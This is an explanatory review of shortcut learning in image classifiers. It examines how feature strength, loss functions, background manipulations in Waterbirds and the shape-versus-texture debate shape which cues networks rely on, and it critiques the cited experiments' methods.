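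### Early stopping and weight penalties

A linear model trained by gradient descent learns a strong feature much faster than a faint one. In the example with a shortcut 64 times as strong, the larger eigenvalue is about 10,000 times the smaller one. For a long stretch of training, the model has fitted the shortcut but barely started to learn the core feature. If training stops then, the resulting classifier follows the shortcut.

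With the 32-fold amplification used in the activation-function comparison, the ratio is about 3,700 for a linear model without hidden layers. Hermann and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps, so it would not be surprising if their linear networks kept a little bias.

A weight penalty has a similar effect even when training runs to the end. Developers often add the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant, to the loss to keep the weights small. Multiplying *z*_c by 0.37 takes a weight of 0.37, while multiplying *z*_s by 0.15 takes a weight of only 0.0024, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the core feature.

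The table below gives the solutions for this example, with squared error and a core amplification of 1.

| Training | Multiplier on the shortcut | Multiplier on the core feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fully fitted, no penalty | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Stopped once the shortcut is fitted | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Fully fitted, penalty constant 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Fully fitted, penalty constant 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Fully fitted, penalty constant 1 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

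Every row uses the same data and model. At a penalty constant of 1, the model gives the shortcut twice the weight of the core feature, although the core feature predicts better.

### Cross-entropy and the largest margin

Scale also matters when many linear classifiers fit the training data perfectly. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied such a case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, using inputs of 300 numbers each. One number is the label itself, +1 or −1, which they call the stable feature. Another is the shortcut, which matches the label 90% of the time and is multiplied by 10. The other 298 are random noise.

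A linear model trained on 1,000 examples with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, classified all of them correctly. One of its inputs contained the label, yet even after 50,000 passes through the training set it scored below 40% on test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time. The final training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimisation had not stalled.

The cause is the way cross-entropy behaves on separable data. The margin of an example is the model's output times the label, so it is positive when the answer is right. Cross-entropy keeps falling as margins grow, and a model that already separates the classes can always lower it by increasing all its weights, so no finite solution is best. Soudry and colleagues had already shown that under gradient descent, the direction of the weights approaches that of the smallest weights that give every training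 example a margin of at least 1.

Keeping weights small favours features with large values. To reach a margin of 1, the stable feature needs a weight of 1 but the shortcut needs only 0.1, so the shortcut's squared weight is 100 times smaller. The shortcut gives the wrong answer on about 100 training examples, which Puli and colleagues call the leftover group, and the model memorises these through their noise values. If there were one leftover example and the model used that example's noise values as weights, its margin would rise by about 298, while any other example's margin would typically rise or fall by only about 17. The model can therefore correct a few exceptions with little effect on the rest.

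The test results match this account. Accuracy was about 90% on examples where the shortcut gave the right answer and about 30% on the others. A model that relied more on the stable feature than on the shortcut would have scored at least 50% on both groups.

Puli and colleagues proved that the largest-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the stable feature when the shortcut fails on fewer than a tenth of the examples, the inputs include enough noise dimensions, and the shortcut is strong enough. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. In their experiment, the shortcut fails on about a tenth of the examples, which is close to the limit in the first condition. Reliance on the shortcut persisted when they added a penalty on squared weights, and when they trained neural networks instead of linear models.

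This result fits with the scaling argument. In Hermann and colleagues' data the classes overlap, so cross-entropy would have a single best solution, which amplification would not affect. Separable data don't guarantee this. In Puli and colleagues' data the stable feature determines the label, so the optimal classifier ignores the shortcut and all of the model's reliance on it counts as shortcut bias.

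Puli and colleagues propose changing the loss. They prove that if a linear model with fewer weights than examples gives every training example the same margin, it uses only the stable feature. Their margin-control losses fall as the margin grows to a threshold and rise beyond it, which pushes all margins towards one value. They report that these losses reduced shortcut learning on several vision and language tasks without needing labels for the shortcut.

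### Unequal and spread-out clusters

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (February 2026) disputes that margins are the main cause and argues that linear networks favour shortcuts even under squared error. Its training data form the unequal clusters described earlier, and the shortcut predicts the correct label in the largest ones. It also calls Hermann and colleagues' assumption of a small spread "somewhat risky", because examples in real data sets are scattered.

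For a linear network, the eigenvalue of a pattern is the average variance within clusters plus an amount that grows with the size of the clusters along that pattern. The network therefore learns the majority clusters first. The paper also gives the weights after training has finished. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster *k* has the size

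*w*_k = π_k *m*_k / (*v* + π_k *m*_k²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, *m*_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and *v* is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters have centres at distance 1 from zero, one with 90% of the examples and the other with 10%. If *v* is 0.001, their weights are 0.999 and 0.990, so cluster size hardly matters. If *v* is 0.1, the weights are 0.90 and 0.50, so the larger cluster has much more influence, and the network learns its pattern five times as fast as the smaller cluster's.

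The disagreement with Hermann and colleagues is smaller than it looks. The formula describes the best linear fit to the training distribution, and a network that reaches this fit relies on the shortcut exactly as much as the best linear model does. Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtracting an optimal baseline, so if that baseline is linear, much of the shortcut's dominance would not count as bias. The formula does show that a fully trained linear network can perform badly on minority examples even when it matches the best linear fit.

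The paper also tests whether controlling the margin would reduce the bias. It adds Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on the squared size of the network's output to the cross-entropy. A very strong penalty drives all outputs towards zero. The ratios between the weights then approach those that squared error produces, so the shortcut keeps its influence. With squared error, the penalty does not change the ratios at all. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on four clusters in a plane behaved the same way, and the paper's measurements on photographs are consistent with this.

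Puli and colleagues reach a different conclusion about margin control because the core feature in their data has no noise. One linear model can therefore give every example the same margin, and minimizing squared error also selects that model. When the clusters are scattered, no linear model can do this. A developer can reasonably expect margin control to help when the core feature determines the label and the model can extract it cleanly, but has less reason to expect this when the core feature is noisy.

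### Networks that depend on a few directions

The kernel theorems cover the lazy regime, in which a network's weights barely change during training. In the rich regime, the starting weights are scaled so that training changes them substantially and the network learns new features. Morwani and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer in both regimes and found a strong preference for a simple feature in each.

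Under one definition, a network is simplicity-biased if its output depends almost entirely on a few directions in the input, even though the remaining directions contain enough information for another model to classify well. One test for this splits each of two inputs into the part the network relies on and the remainder, then combines the first part of one input with the remainder of the other. A biased network treats the mixture like the input that supplied the part it relies on.

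Their main theorem concerns data whose coordinates are independent within each class. One coordinate separates the classes with a single threshold, and any number of others may also separate them, but only with a nonlinear rule. If a very wide ReLU network in the rich regime converges on such data, then under some technical conditions it uses only the linear coordinate, even though it could combine all the features.

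The theorem depends on the linear feature's strength as well as its simplicity. The linear coordinate must have an absolute value of at least 1, while the positive examples in the other coordinates must include the values −1 and 1. A matching result for the lazy regime uses a more specialised data set and requires the linear coordinate to be at least seven times as large as the others. Neither theorem covers a weak linear feature alongside strong nonlinear ones.

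Morwani and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs, using the 2,048 numbers that a pretrained ResNet-50 produces for each one as inputs to a new network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units. The table gives the rich-regime results, with those for the mixed inputs in the last two columns. Imagenette is a ten-class set of photographs.

| Data | Directions kept | Ordinary accuracy | Agreement with the input that supplied those directions | Agreement with the input that supplied the rest |
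|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

Three directions out of 2,048 almost completely determined the Waterbirds decisions. The 62.5% in the last column is probably close to chance, because fewer than a quarter of the training photographs show waterbirds, so two photographs picked at random often share a label. Changing the remainder still changed the network's outputs by 25% to 39%, so the other directions affected its confidence more than its answers.

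The directions were harder to find in the lazy regime because the first layer's weights did not concentrate on a few directions. Morwani and colleagues instead searched for a suitable set by optimisation. For ten-class Imagenette they needed 15 directions, and agreement fell to 68.3%, while ordinary accuracy was 80.0%.

These experiments show that a network may use a small part of the information available to it, but they do not show which part. The three Waterbirds directions could represent the bird, the background or a mixture of the two.

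## Running the test on images: object size, background and noise

An experimenter can find out which part of an image a network uses by changing one part and seeing whether the network's decisions change. Wolff and Wolff (2021) did this in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, using synthetic images that varied in shape, texture and colour. They varied the amount of signal and noise in these features and tested which ones convolutional networks preferred.

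In Wolff and Wolff's experiments, the networks preferred features with a stronger signal and less noise, whether these were textures, shapes or colours. When two objects in an image pointed to different labels, the networks also preferred the one that covered more pixels, according to Hermann and colleagues, whose own image experiments build on this work. Wolff and Wolff present their results as guidance for a model that would predict such preferences.

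The effect of size is better evidence of availability than the effect of noise, because noise usually changes predictivity as well. But networks do not always rely on larger features. Hermann and colleagues cite work by Malhotra and colleagues (2020) in which networks classified images by individual diagnostic pixels instead of larger content. A single pixel can have the same value in every image of a class while the objects vary, so a signal's consistency probably matters as well as its area.

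### A circle against a square

Hermann and colleagues turned the two hidden numbers of their Gaussian design into pictures 224 pixels wide. Each picture contains a circle and a square, placed at random without overlapping. The circle's colour gives the value of the shortcut, and the square's colour gives that of the core feature. The square covers 400 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, and the circle covers between one and five times as many. They trained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights and calculated its shortcut bias as before.

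When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network's bias toward the circle grew with the circle's size. With the circle four times as large as the square, the network was biased toward it even when it was less predictive.

The network may have gained little accuracy by telling the two objects apart. If both use the same colour scale, the average colour of the picture is a sum of the two features, weighted by area. With a circle four times the size of the square, a correlation of 0.6 and both predictivities at 0.9, a classifier that used only this average would be right 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the optimal classifier. Lowering the shortcut's predictivity to 0.85 changes these figures to about 88% and 90.7%, a wider but still small gap.

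Some classifiers weight objects by area because of their scoring rule, not because they learned to. A diffusion classifier uses an image-generating model to choose between captions, picking the caption that lets the model reconstruct the picture with the smallest total error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that large objects dominate this total, even when they are irrelevant to the question, because the error is summed over pixels. Training a classifier to rely less on shortcuts would therefore not remove this bias.

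The size ratios in the circle experiment are not comparable with the amplification ratios in the earlier experiments. Quadrupling the area only doubles a feature's strength, but Hermann and colleagues treat it as an amplification of four. This does not affect the direction of their result.

### Waterbirds and CelebA against the optimal classifier

For photographs, Hermann and colleagues first varied predictivity. They trained ResNet-18 networks on 1,200 images from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and changing how often the background matched the label, then tested them on 1,000 congruent and 1,000 incongruent images. They ran a similar experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits with yes-or-no labels, using "attractive" as the core feature and "smiling" as the shortcut.

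In both data sets, raising the shortcut's predictivity sharply increased the networks' accuracy on congruent images and reduced it on incongruent ones. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to this change. Since predictivity could not explain the difference, Hermann and colleagues concluded by elimination that the background is more available than the bird, and the smile more available than attractiveness.

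Area cannot be the whole explanation, because a smile takes up less of a portrait than the face that the network has to judge. "Attractive" is also an awkward core feature because it records an annotator's opinion. Even a perfect analysis of the face might not recover the label, so the optimal classifier has an advantage that no network could match.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that, for Waterbirds, the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a small convolutional network concentrated on the background. This provides some evidence that does not depend on elimination.

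### Six changes to the background

Elimination also doesn't show what makes the background available. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered the pictures in six ways, using outlines to separate the birds from the background. The training sets had 800 to 1,200 images, with eight types of bird in each class, and the test set had 400 incongruent images. The researchers trained at least 500 networks for each alteration.

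| Change | Range | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bird size | 5% to 95% | More or less detail visible in the bird |
| Patch removal | 1 to 8 squares of a 3 × 3 grid, with the bird in the centre | Almost no background left at 8 |
| Colour | Colour or greyscale | A coloured bird stands out against grey |
| Low-pass filter, which removes fine detail | Cutoff from 224 down to 2 cycles per image | A sharp bird stands out against a blur |
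| Uniform noise | Amplitude from 0 to 255 | Strong noise hides the scene |
| Perlin noise, which has smooth, cloud-like patterns | Several intensities, with uniform noise added | Noise hides large shapes as well as fine detail |

Networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, and when the background was partly missing, grey, blurred or noisy. The background's predictivity explained only part of the variation. As a check, Hermann and colleagues used four methods to highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's decision. They found that a network trained on birds at 40% size relied mainly on the background, while one trained on birds at 80% size relied mainly on the birds.

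This is better evidence than the elimination argument, because the experimenters set the size, colour and noise without looking at which feature the networks used. However, enlarging the bird not only leaves less background but also makes the bill and feet easier to see, so the networks may have started using the bird because the core feature became more available. The experimenters acknowledge in a caption that this change affects the availability of both the bird and the background.

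The other five changes do not alter the bird's pixels, but they can still make the bird easier to find, because a sharp, coloured bird is easier to separate from a grey or blurred scene.

A second problem is that the changes can alter the background's predictivity as well as its availability. A background predictivity of 0.95 means that 95% of the original backgrounds match the label. If noise makes some lakes indistinguishable from forests, the altered background predicts the label less than 95% of the time, so even an optimal classifier would rely on it less. Mild changes, such as removing a single patch, are unlikely to cause this problem, but extreme ones almost certainly do. Removing colour is probably the least affected of the six changes, because a person can usually tell water from forest in a black-and-white photograph.

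### The effect of pretraining

Hermann and colleagues repeated the six manipulations with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, which they froze, training only a new final layer. These networks were also sensitive to changes in the background, but pretraining helped. The researchers suggest this may be because of invariances the network learned on ImageNet.

Only the final layer was trained on Waterbirds, and it is a linear classifier. If a linear classifier has one best solution and is trained until it reaches it, the scale of its inputs doesn't affect its predictions. These classifiers were trained for 15 passes with a small weight penalty, which may be too little training for the faint features to catch up. The frozen layers also determine how strongly each feature appears in the classifier's inputs. If ImageNet training left the background with a stronger signal than the bird, the classifier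 would learn the background first.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks without it were ResNet-18s in which every layer was trained, for 30 passes over the data. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made the comparison within one architecture in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a ResNet-50 on the standard Waterbirds data, starting either with or without ImageNet weights. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 74.9% with pretraining and 6.9% without it.

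On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the same comparison gave 46.9% and 39.8%, a much smaller difference. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the contrast to the size of the data sets. Waterbirds has only about 4,800 training images, which makes it hard to learn useful features from scratch.

### Whether the networks could read the bird

This explanation is a problem for the elimination argument. The optimal classifier that Hermann and colleagues use as a baseline is given the correct kind of bird and background for each image, while a ResNet-18 has to learn to recognize both from 1,200 photographs.

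The bird category is hard to learn. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists 17 kinds of bird as waterbirds, including pelicans, puffins, terns and mallards, and counts every other species as a landbird. The backgrounds come from only four types of scene.

Several results suggest that a network trained on so few images learns to recognize the birds poorly. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) trained a model on Waterbirds images in which birds and backgrounds were unrelated, so the background could not act as a shortcut. The model reached only 90% accuracy, even though its training sets had 3,510 images, almost three times as many as Hermann and colleagues used. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained all the layers of a network from scratch on a balanced set of Waterbirds images, and its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background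 was 35.6%. The background did not predict the type of bird in that set, so a preference for a predictive background cannot explain the low accuracy.

If a network often misidentifies a cue, that changes what the best classifier should do. As a made-up example, suppose a network identifies the bird correctly 75% of the time and the background 95% of the time, with independent errors. The table shows how likely the bird is to indicate the right label when the two cues conflict.

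| Background predictivity | Bird right, with perfect reading | Bird right, with the network's reading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 32% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 23% |

With perfect reading, the best rule follows the bird in every row, but with the network's reading accuracy it switches to the background once the background's predictivity passes about 0.77. A network could therefore make the best possible use of what it can read and still look heavily biased compared with the perfect-reading baseline.

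The background would still be more available in this case, because availability includes how easily a network can extract a feature. But the results would not show that the network gives the background more weight than it should. The remedy also depends on whether the network can recognize the bird. If it cannot, a developer needs more photographs or a pretrained network. If it can but relies on the background anyway, changing the loss or the final layer might be enough.

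### Two cues a pretrained network can read

Kirichenko and colleagues' pretrained networks come close to the second situation. They placed the test birds on a plain grey background to see whether the networks could identify them without background cues. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which for the grey images is the accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
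|---|---|---|
| Background matches the label 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained with a perfectly predictive background identified birds on a grey background almost as well as one trained only on such images. It could recognise the birds, but it did badly on ordinary images because the background affected its decisions.

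Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the networks had to classify the background and the bird became the shortcut. When the bird matched the background in 95% of the training images, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 77.4%, close to the 73.8% for the original task. In this setting, the two features interfered with each other about equally.

The clearest comparison uses the training set in which bird and background always match, because the original and reversed tasks then have the same images and labels. Networks trained to name the background were right on 77.5% of the test images, half of which are incongruent. If they were right on nearly all the congruent images, they followed the background on about 55% of the incongruent ones and the bird on about 45%.

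For a pretrained ResNet-50, neither the bird nor the background has a large advantage when both are perfectly predictive. Their availability would lead us to expect this, because the network also recognizes the two about equally well in isolation. Whether the background is more available than the bird therefore depends on the particular network and its training history. It is probably much more true of a ResNet trained from scratch on a thousand images than of a pretrained one.

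### What a cleaner test would need

The test first needs a baseline that allows for the network's errors in recognizing each feature. A researcher can train the same architecture on the same number of images with only the bird visible, and again with only the background visible. The two accuracies indicate how well the network can recognize each feature. The baseline would then be the optimal rule for combining features recognized that accurately, instead of the rule that assumes perfect recognition. Repeating the experiment with more images would show whether the apparent bias shrinks as the network learns to recognize the bird.

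Images that contain a single feature need some care, because cutting the bird out of a photograph leaves a bird-shaped hole. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), which tests networks on pictures of clothing with added shortcuts, fills the object's region with the average background of the data set so that the object's shape doesn't leak. A blank region can also act as evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues note that when the upper digit in a paired image is blacked out, the empty space resembles a 1 more than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

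After each change to the background, the researcher should train a network on the altered backgrounds alone and keep the change only if the network's accuracy stays the same. Enlarging the bird in a fixed frame always removes background, so testing size needs a different design. The researcher could keep the bird at one size and vary how much scenery surrounds it, filling the rest of the frame with a uniform colour. That colour should touch the bird equally in every version, so that the bird does not become easier to pick out.

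Testing on more finely graded images would also help. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) points out that existing data sets tend to use binary or coarse manipulations, such as congruent against incongruent pairs. Hermann and colleagues graded their changes to the training images but scored the networks only on incongruent images. Those scores show how often a network follows the bird rather than the background, but not how close each decision was.

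One way to measure this is to use the networks' output scores. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. A researcher can therefore estimate each feature's contribution to a decision and compare it with the log-odds that the network's reading of that feature justifies. If the background's contribution exceeds its log-odds while the bird's does not, the network is giving the background too much weight, and the reason cannot be that it reads the bird poorly.

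## Deciding whether the preference for texture over shape is an availability effect

According to a well-known claim, networks trained on ImageNet classify objects by texture, while people classify them by shape. One proposed explanation is that texture is more available to the networks. The main alternatives are that texture predicts ImageNet labels well and that the standard test exaggerates the preference. An object's texture and shape share the same pixels, so an experimenter can't remove one and leave the other as easily as with a bird and its background. This makes it harder to find out which of them a network uses and why.

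### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested networks and people on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, in 16 everyday categories. The animal textures were mostly close-ups of skin or fur. For manufactured objects, they used pictures of many copies of the object, such as a large group of bottles. They kept only photographs that all four of their networks classified correctly.

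They then combined the photographs by style transfer, which alters one image until its fine-scale statistics match those of another while its layout stays roughly the same. This produced 1,280 images, and they excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. The shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture.

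| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The people in this table received neutral instructions. Another group was told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, but still showed a substantial shape bias.

Geirhos and colleagues also made a version of ImageNet in which each photograph is repainted in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicates the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not force a network to use texture. The painted textures still covered the whole picture, but the network learned to disregard them, which shows that being easy to extract is not enough to make a network use a feature that has no predictive value.

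### Where the bias comes from

If texture were easier for convolutional networks to learn than shape, they should learn it faster and from fewer examples. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) tested this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on cue-conflict images. The labels followed shape in some runs and texture in others, so the target feature always predicted the label perfectly. The networks learned shape at least as easily as texture.

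Nobody knows how accurately an ideal classifier could recover each cue from those images, so the comparison may not be fair. It is fairer for the images of large letters made of small ones, where both tasks are equally solvable. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and in less time. These experiments measure availability separately from preference, and they are evidence against the idea that texture is always more available. However, the small letters are only a rough substitute for textures like fur or bark, because they are themselves shapes.

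Changing the training images had a much larger effect than changing the network. The standard ImageNet recipe trains on random crops that each cover between 8% and 100% of the photograph. A small crop of an elephant may contain only skin, which still identifies the animal but doesn't show its outline. When Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used crops from the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, and the other three networks they compared also moved toward shape. Random cropping therefore makes the outline less predictive in the images the network receives, but ResNet-50 kept most of its texture preference when trained on centre crops.

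They also distorted colours, blurred images and added noise during training. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| ResNet-50 training | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
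| + noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| + stronger distortions | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Like the noisy backgrounds in Waterbirds, these changes do not separate availability from predictivity. The loss of ImageNet accuracy in the lower rows suggests the texture had been useful.

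Architecture and training objective had smaller effects. A network that replaced convolution with local attention, in which the network computes how much weight to give each neighbouring position, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a matched ResNet-50. Networks designed to resemble the visual system of primates had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%. SimCLR, which learns without labels by matching distorted copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0%, but a network trained with labels on the same distortions reached 40.4%. The distortions therefore probably account for most of SimCLR's advantage over ordinary training, which gave 21.9%.

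Hermann, Chen and Kornblith then trained linear probes to identify the shape and texture of cue-conflict images from the activations of ImageNet networks, with chance accuracy at 6.25%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes identified shape 77.9% of the time and texture 65.6%. In the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks classified mostly by texture, which was the more decodable feature in ResNet-50 but not in AlexNet. The probes measured the networks after training, so they are a poor guide to initial availability. They do show that the networks had not simply failed to extract shape, although shape became harder to decode in the layers closest to the output.

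### Why texture might be more available

Texture could be more available than shape because it covers a large area, it repeats, and a network can identify it from a small patch without relating distant parts of the image. Area and repetition are forms of amplification. Hermann and colleagues propose that networks favour textures and backgrounds because both have a large pixel footprint, and they intended the large circle in their synthetic images to stand in for them. Their experiment supports the role of area, but the circle is uniformly coloured, so it does not test the effect of repetition or of being identifiable from a small patch.

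The argument from area applies better to the cue-conflict images than to ordinary photographs. In a photograph of an elephant, the skin stops at the elephant's outline, but style transfer spreads the skin texture across the whole picture. If the cat in a cue-conflict image fills a quarter of the frame, the elephant skin covers four times the cat's area, which doubles its strength as a signal. A network could therefore respond to texture because the test images amplify it, regardless of what the network learned to prefer during training.

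The usual argument from simplicity suggests that networks should prefer shape to texture. In the smoothed ResNet-50 version of CLIP from *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, nearly all of the shift toward coarse patterns came from a loss of sensitivity to fine detail. Much of the difference between textures is in fine detail, so a preference for simple functions, measured this way, should favour broad shapes. The paper did not test shape against texture.

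### Fading the background texture

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, tested the effect of texture that extends into the background. They placed a white mask over the background of each cue-conflict image and raised its opacity in six steps, from invisible to solid white. Their method came from studies in which children learn a name for a new object and then choose which of two others shares the name. Each trial used an anchor image, a second image with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The network counted as choosing shape if its activations for the anchor were closer to those for the shape match than to those for the texture match.

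Every network chose shape more often as the background faded. With the full texture, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels chose shape in 2% of trials, and with a white background it chose shape slightly more often than texture. The vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, reached 70% to 80% shape choices, including the version trained with CLIP. A ResNet-50 trained without labels using DINO reached nearly 100%.

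Some of this could come from matching pixels, because the anchor and the shape match had the same outline in the same place. A ResNet-50 with random weights also strongly favoured shape, a preference it cannot have learned. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions and varied their size. All the networks still chose shape more than half the time. For networks trained with labels, they also repeated the fading experiment with the original classification procedure and found a very similar pattern.

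The networks were less biased toward shape when the objects were larger. With objects in matching positions, all the networks chose shape in 90% to 100% of trials at a fifth of the original size, but in 60% to 100% at full size. An area effect would predict this, because a larger object displays more of its texture. With shapes and textures the networks had not been trained to classify, most also moved toward texture as the objects grew, and some came to prefer it.

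This is good evidence that the area of the texture affects the result, but it is limited as evidence about availability in two ways. The white mask sharpens the outline as well as removing texture, so it changes both cues. Tartaglini and colleagues also altered only the test images, after training had finished, so they showed that a network responds more strongly to a larger texture, but not that the area of textures in ImageNet led it to prefer them. DINO is a particular problem for a general account because its preference for shape increased with size on the new objects, which Tartaglini and colleagues could not explain.

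Filling an outline with texture does not always reverse the preference. When Geirhos and colleagues cut textures to the shape of another object as a control, the texture bias weakened but remained. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that these silhouettes had lost the object's internal features, such as a cat's eyes, and sometimes contained recognisable pieces of another object. The measured bias thus depends on which parts of each object remain visible.

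### How well texture predicts ImageNet labels

Predictivity could instead explain the preference for texture, because small patches of an ImageNet photograph are often enough to identify its label. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 that can process only small patches and cannot relate one patch to another. Geirhos and colleagues compared them with an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on the painted version. The table gives the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five highest-ranked labels.

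| Network | ImageNet | Painted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0% | 10.0% |

A ResNet-50 reaches 79.0% when texture is uninformative and it must rely mainly on shape. A network that can use only 17-pixel patches reaches 80.3%. This suggests that the two kinds of information predict ImageNet labels about equally well, so predictivity alone would not lead us to expect a four-to-one preference for texture. However, networks limited to 33-pixel patches are more accurate than the ResNet-50 relying mainly on shape, and those patches contain pieces of outline as well as texture. Style transfer also damages shapes. All of these figures measure what a particular network extracted, so the true predictivity of each cue could be higher.

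A ResNet-50 trained on both versions of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the original reached 76.7% accuracy, slightly above the 76.1% from ordinary training, so shape and texture can work together. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found a trade-off when they used their own methods, and suggested that texture may be useful on ImageNet because the data set contains many dog breeds with similar shapes. A ResNet-101 trained on another data set, Open Images, showed a similar texture bias, so the preference is not limited to ImageNet.

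### Whether the test overstates the preference

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, list three faults in the cue-conflict test. The transferred textures contain colour and pieces of outline, so a network may choose the texture's category without relying on texture. The texture also covers the background, which increases its signal in a network that pools evidence from the whole image. Finally, the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

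Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature in ordinary photographs, rather than putting features in conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. To suppress global shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To suppress local shape, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

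| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

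Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. The comparison between columns is too weak to support this conclusion, because the manipulations differ in strength. On the paper's scale, where an untouched image scores 1, the filter left 0.52 of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 0.18 of the shape. Removing more of the texture might have reduced the networks' accuracy much more. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge. Comparisons within a column are more reliable, and they show that better training made the same ResNet-50 far less dependent on local shape.

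Part of the disagreement is about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, which can include small shapes, as in a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count some of those small shapes as local shape. Under either definition, the network depends on information it can get from a small area, and the dispute affects this part of the availability explanation least.

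Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that shape and texture are not equally recognisable. When convolutional networks could choose among all their labels, they recognised the shape in cue-conflict images 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. The usual test considers only the listed categories, which raises the figures to 20% and 30%. These averages give a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list, for the same networks and images.

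People, in contrast, had more trouble identifying textures than shapes. Kim and colleagues measured how much their 88 participants agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes in cue-conflict images but 0.29 for the textures. People's 96% shape bias may therefore be partly due to textures they could not name. People and networks still differ, but the test probably exaggerates both people's preference for shape and networks' preference for texture.

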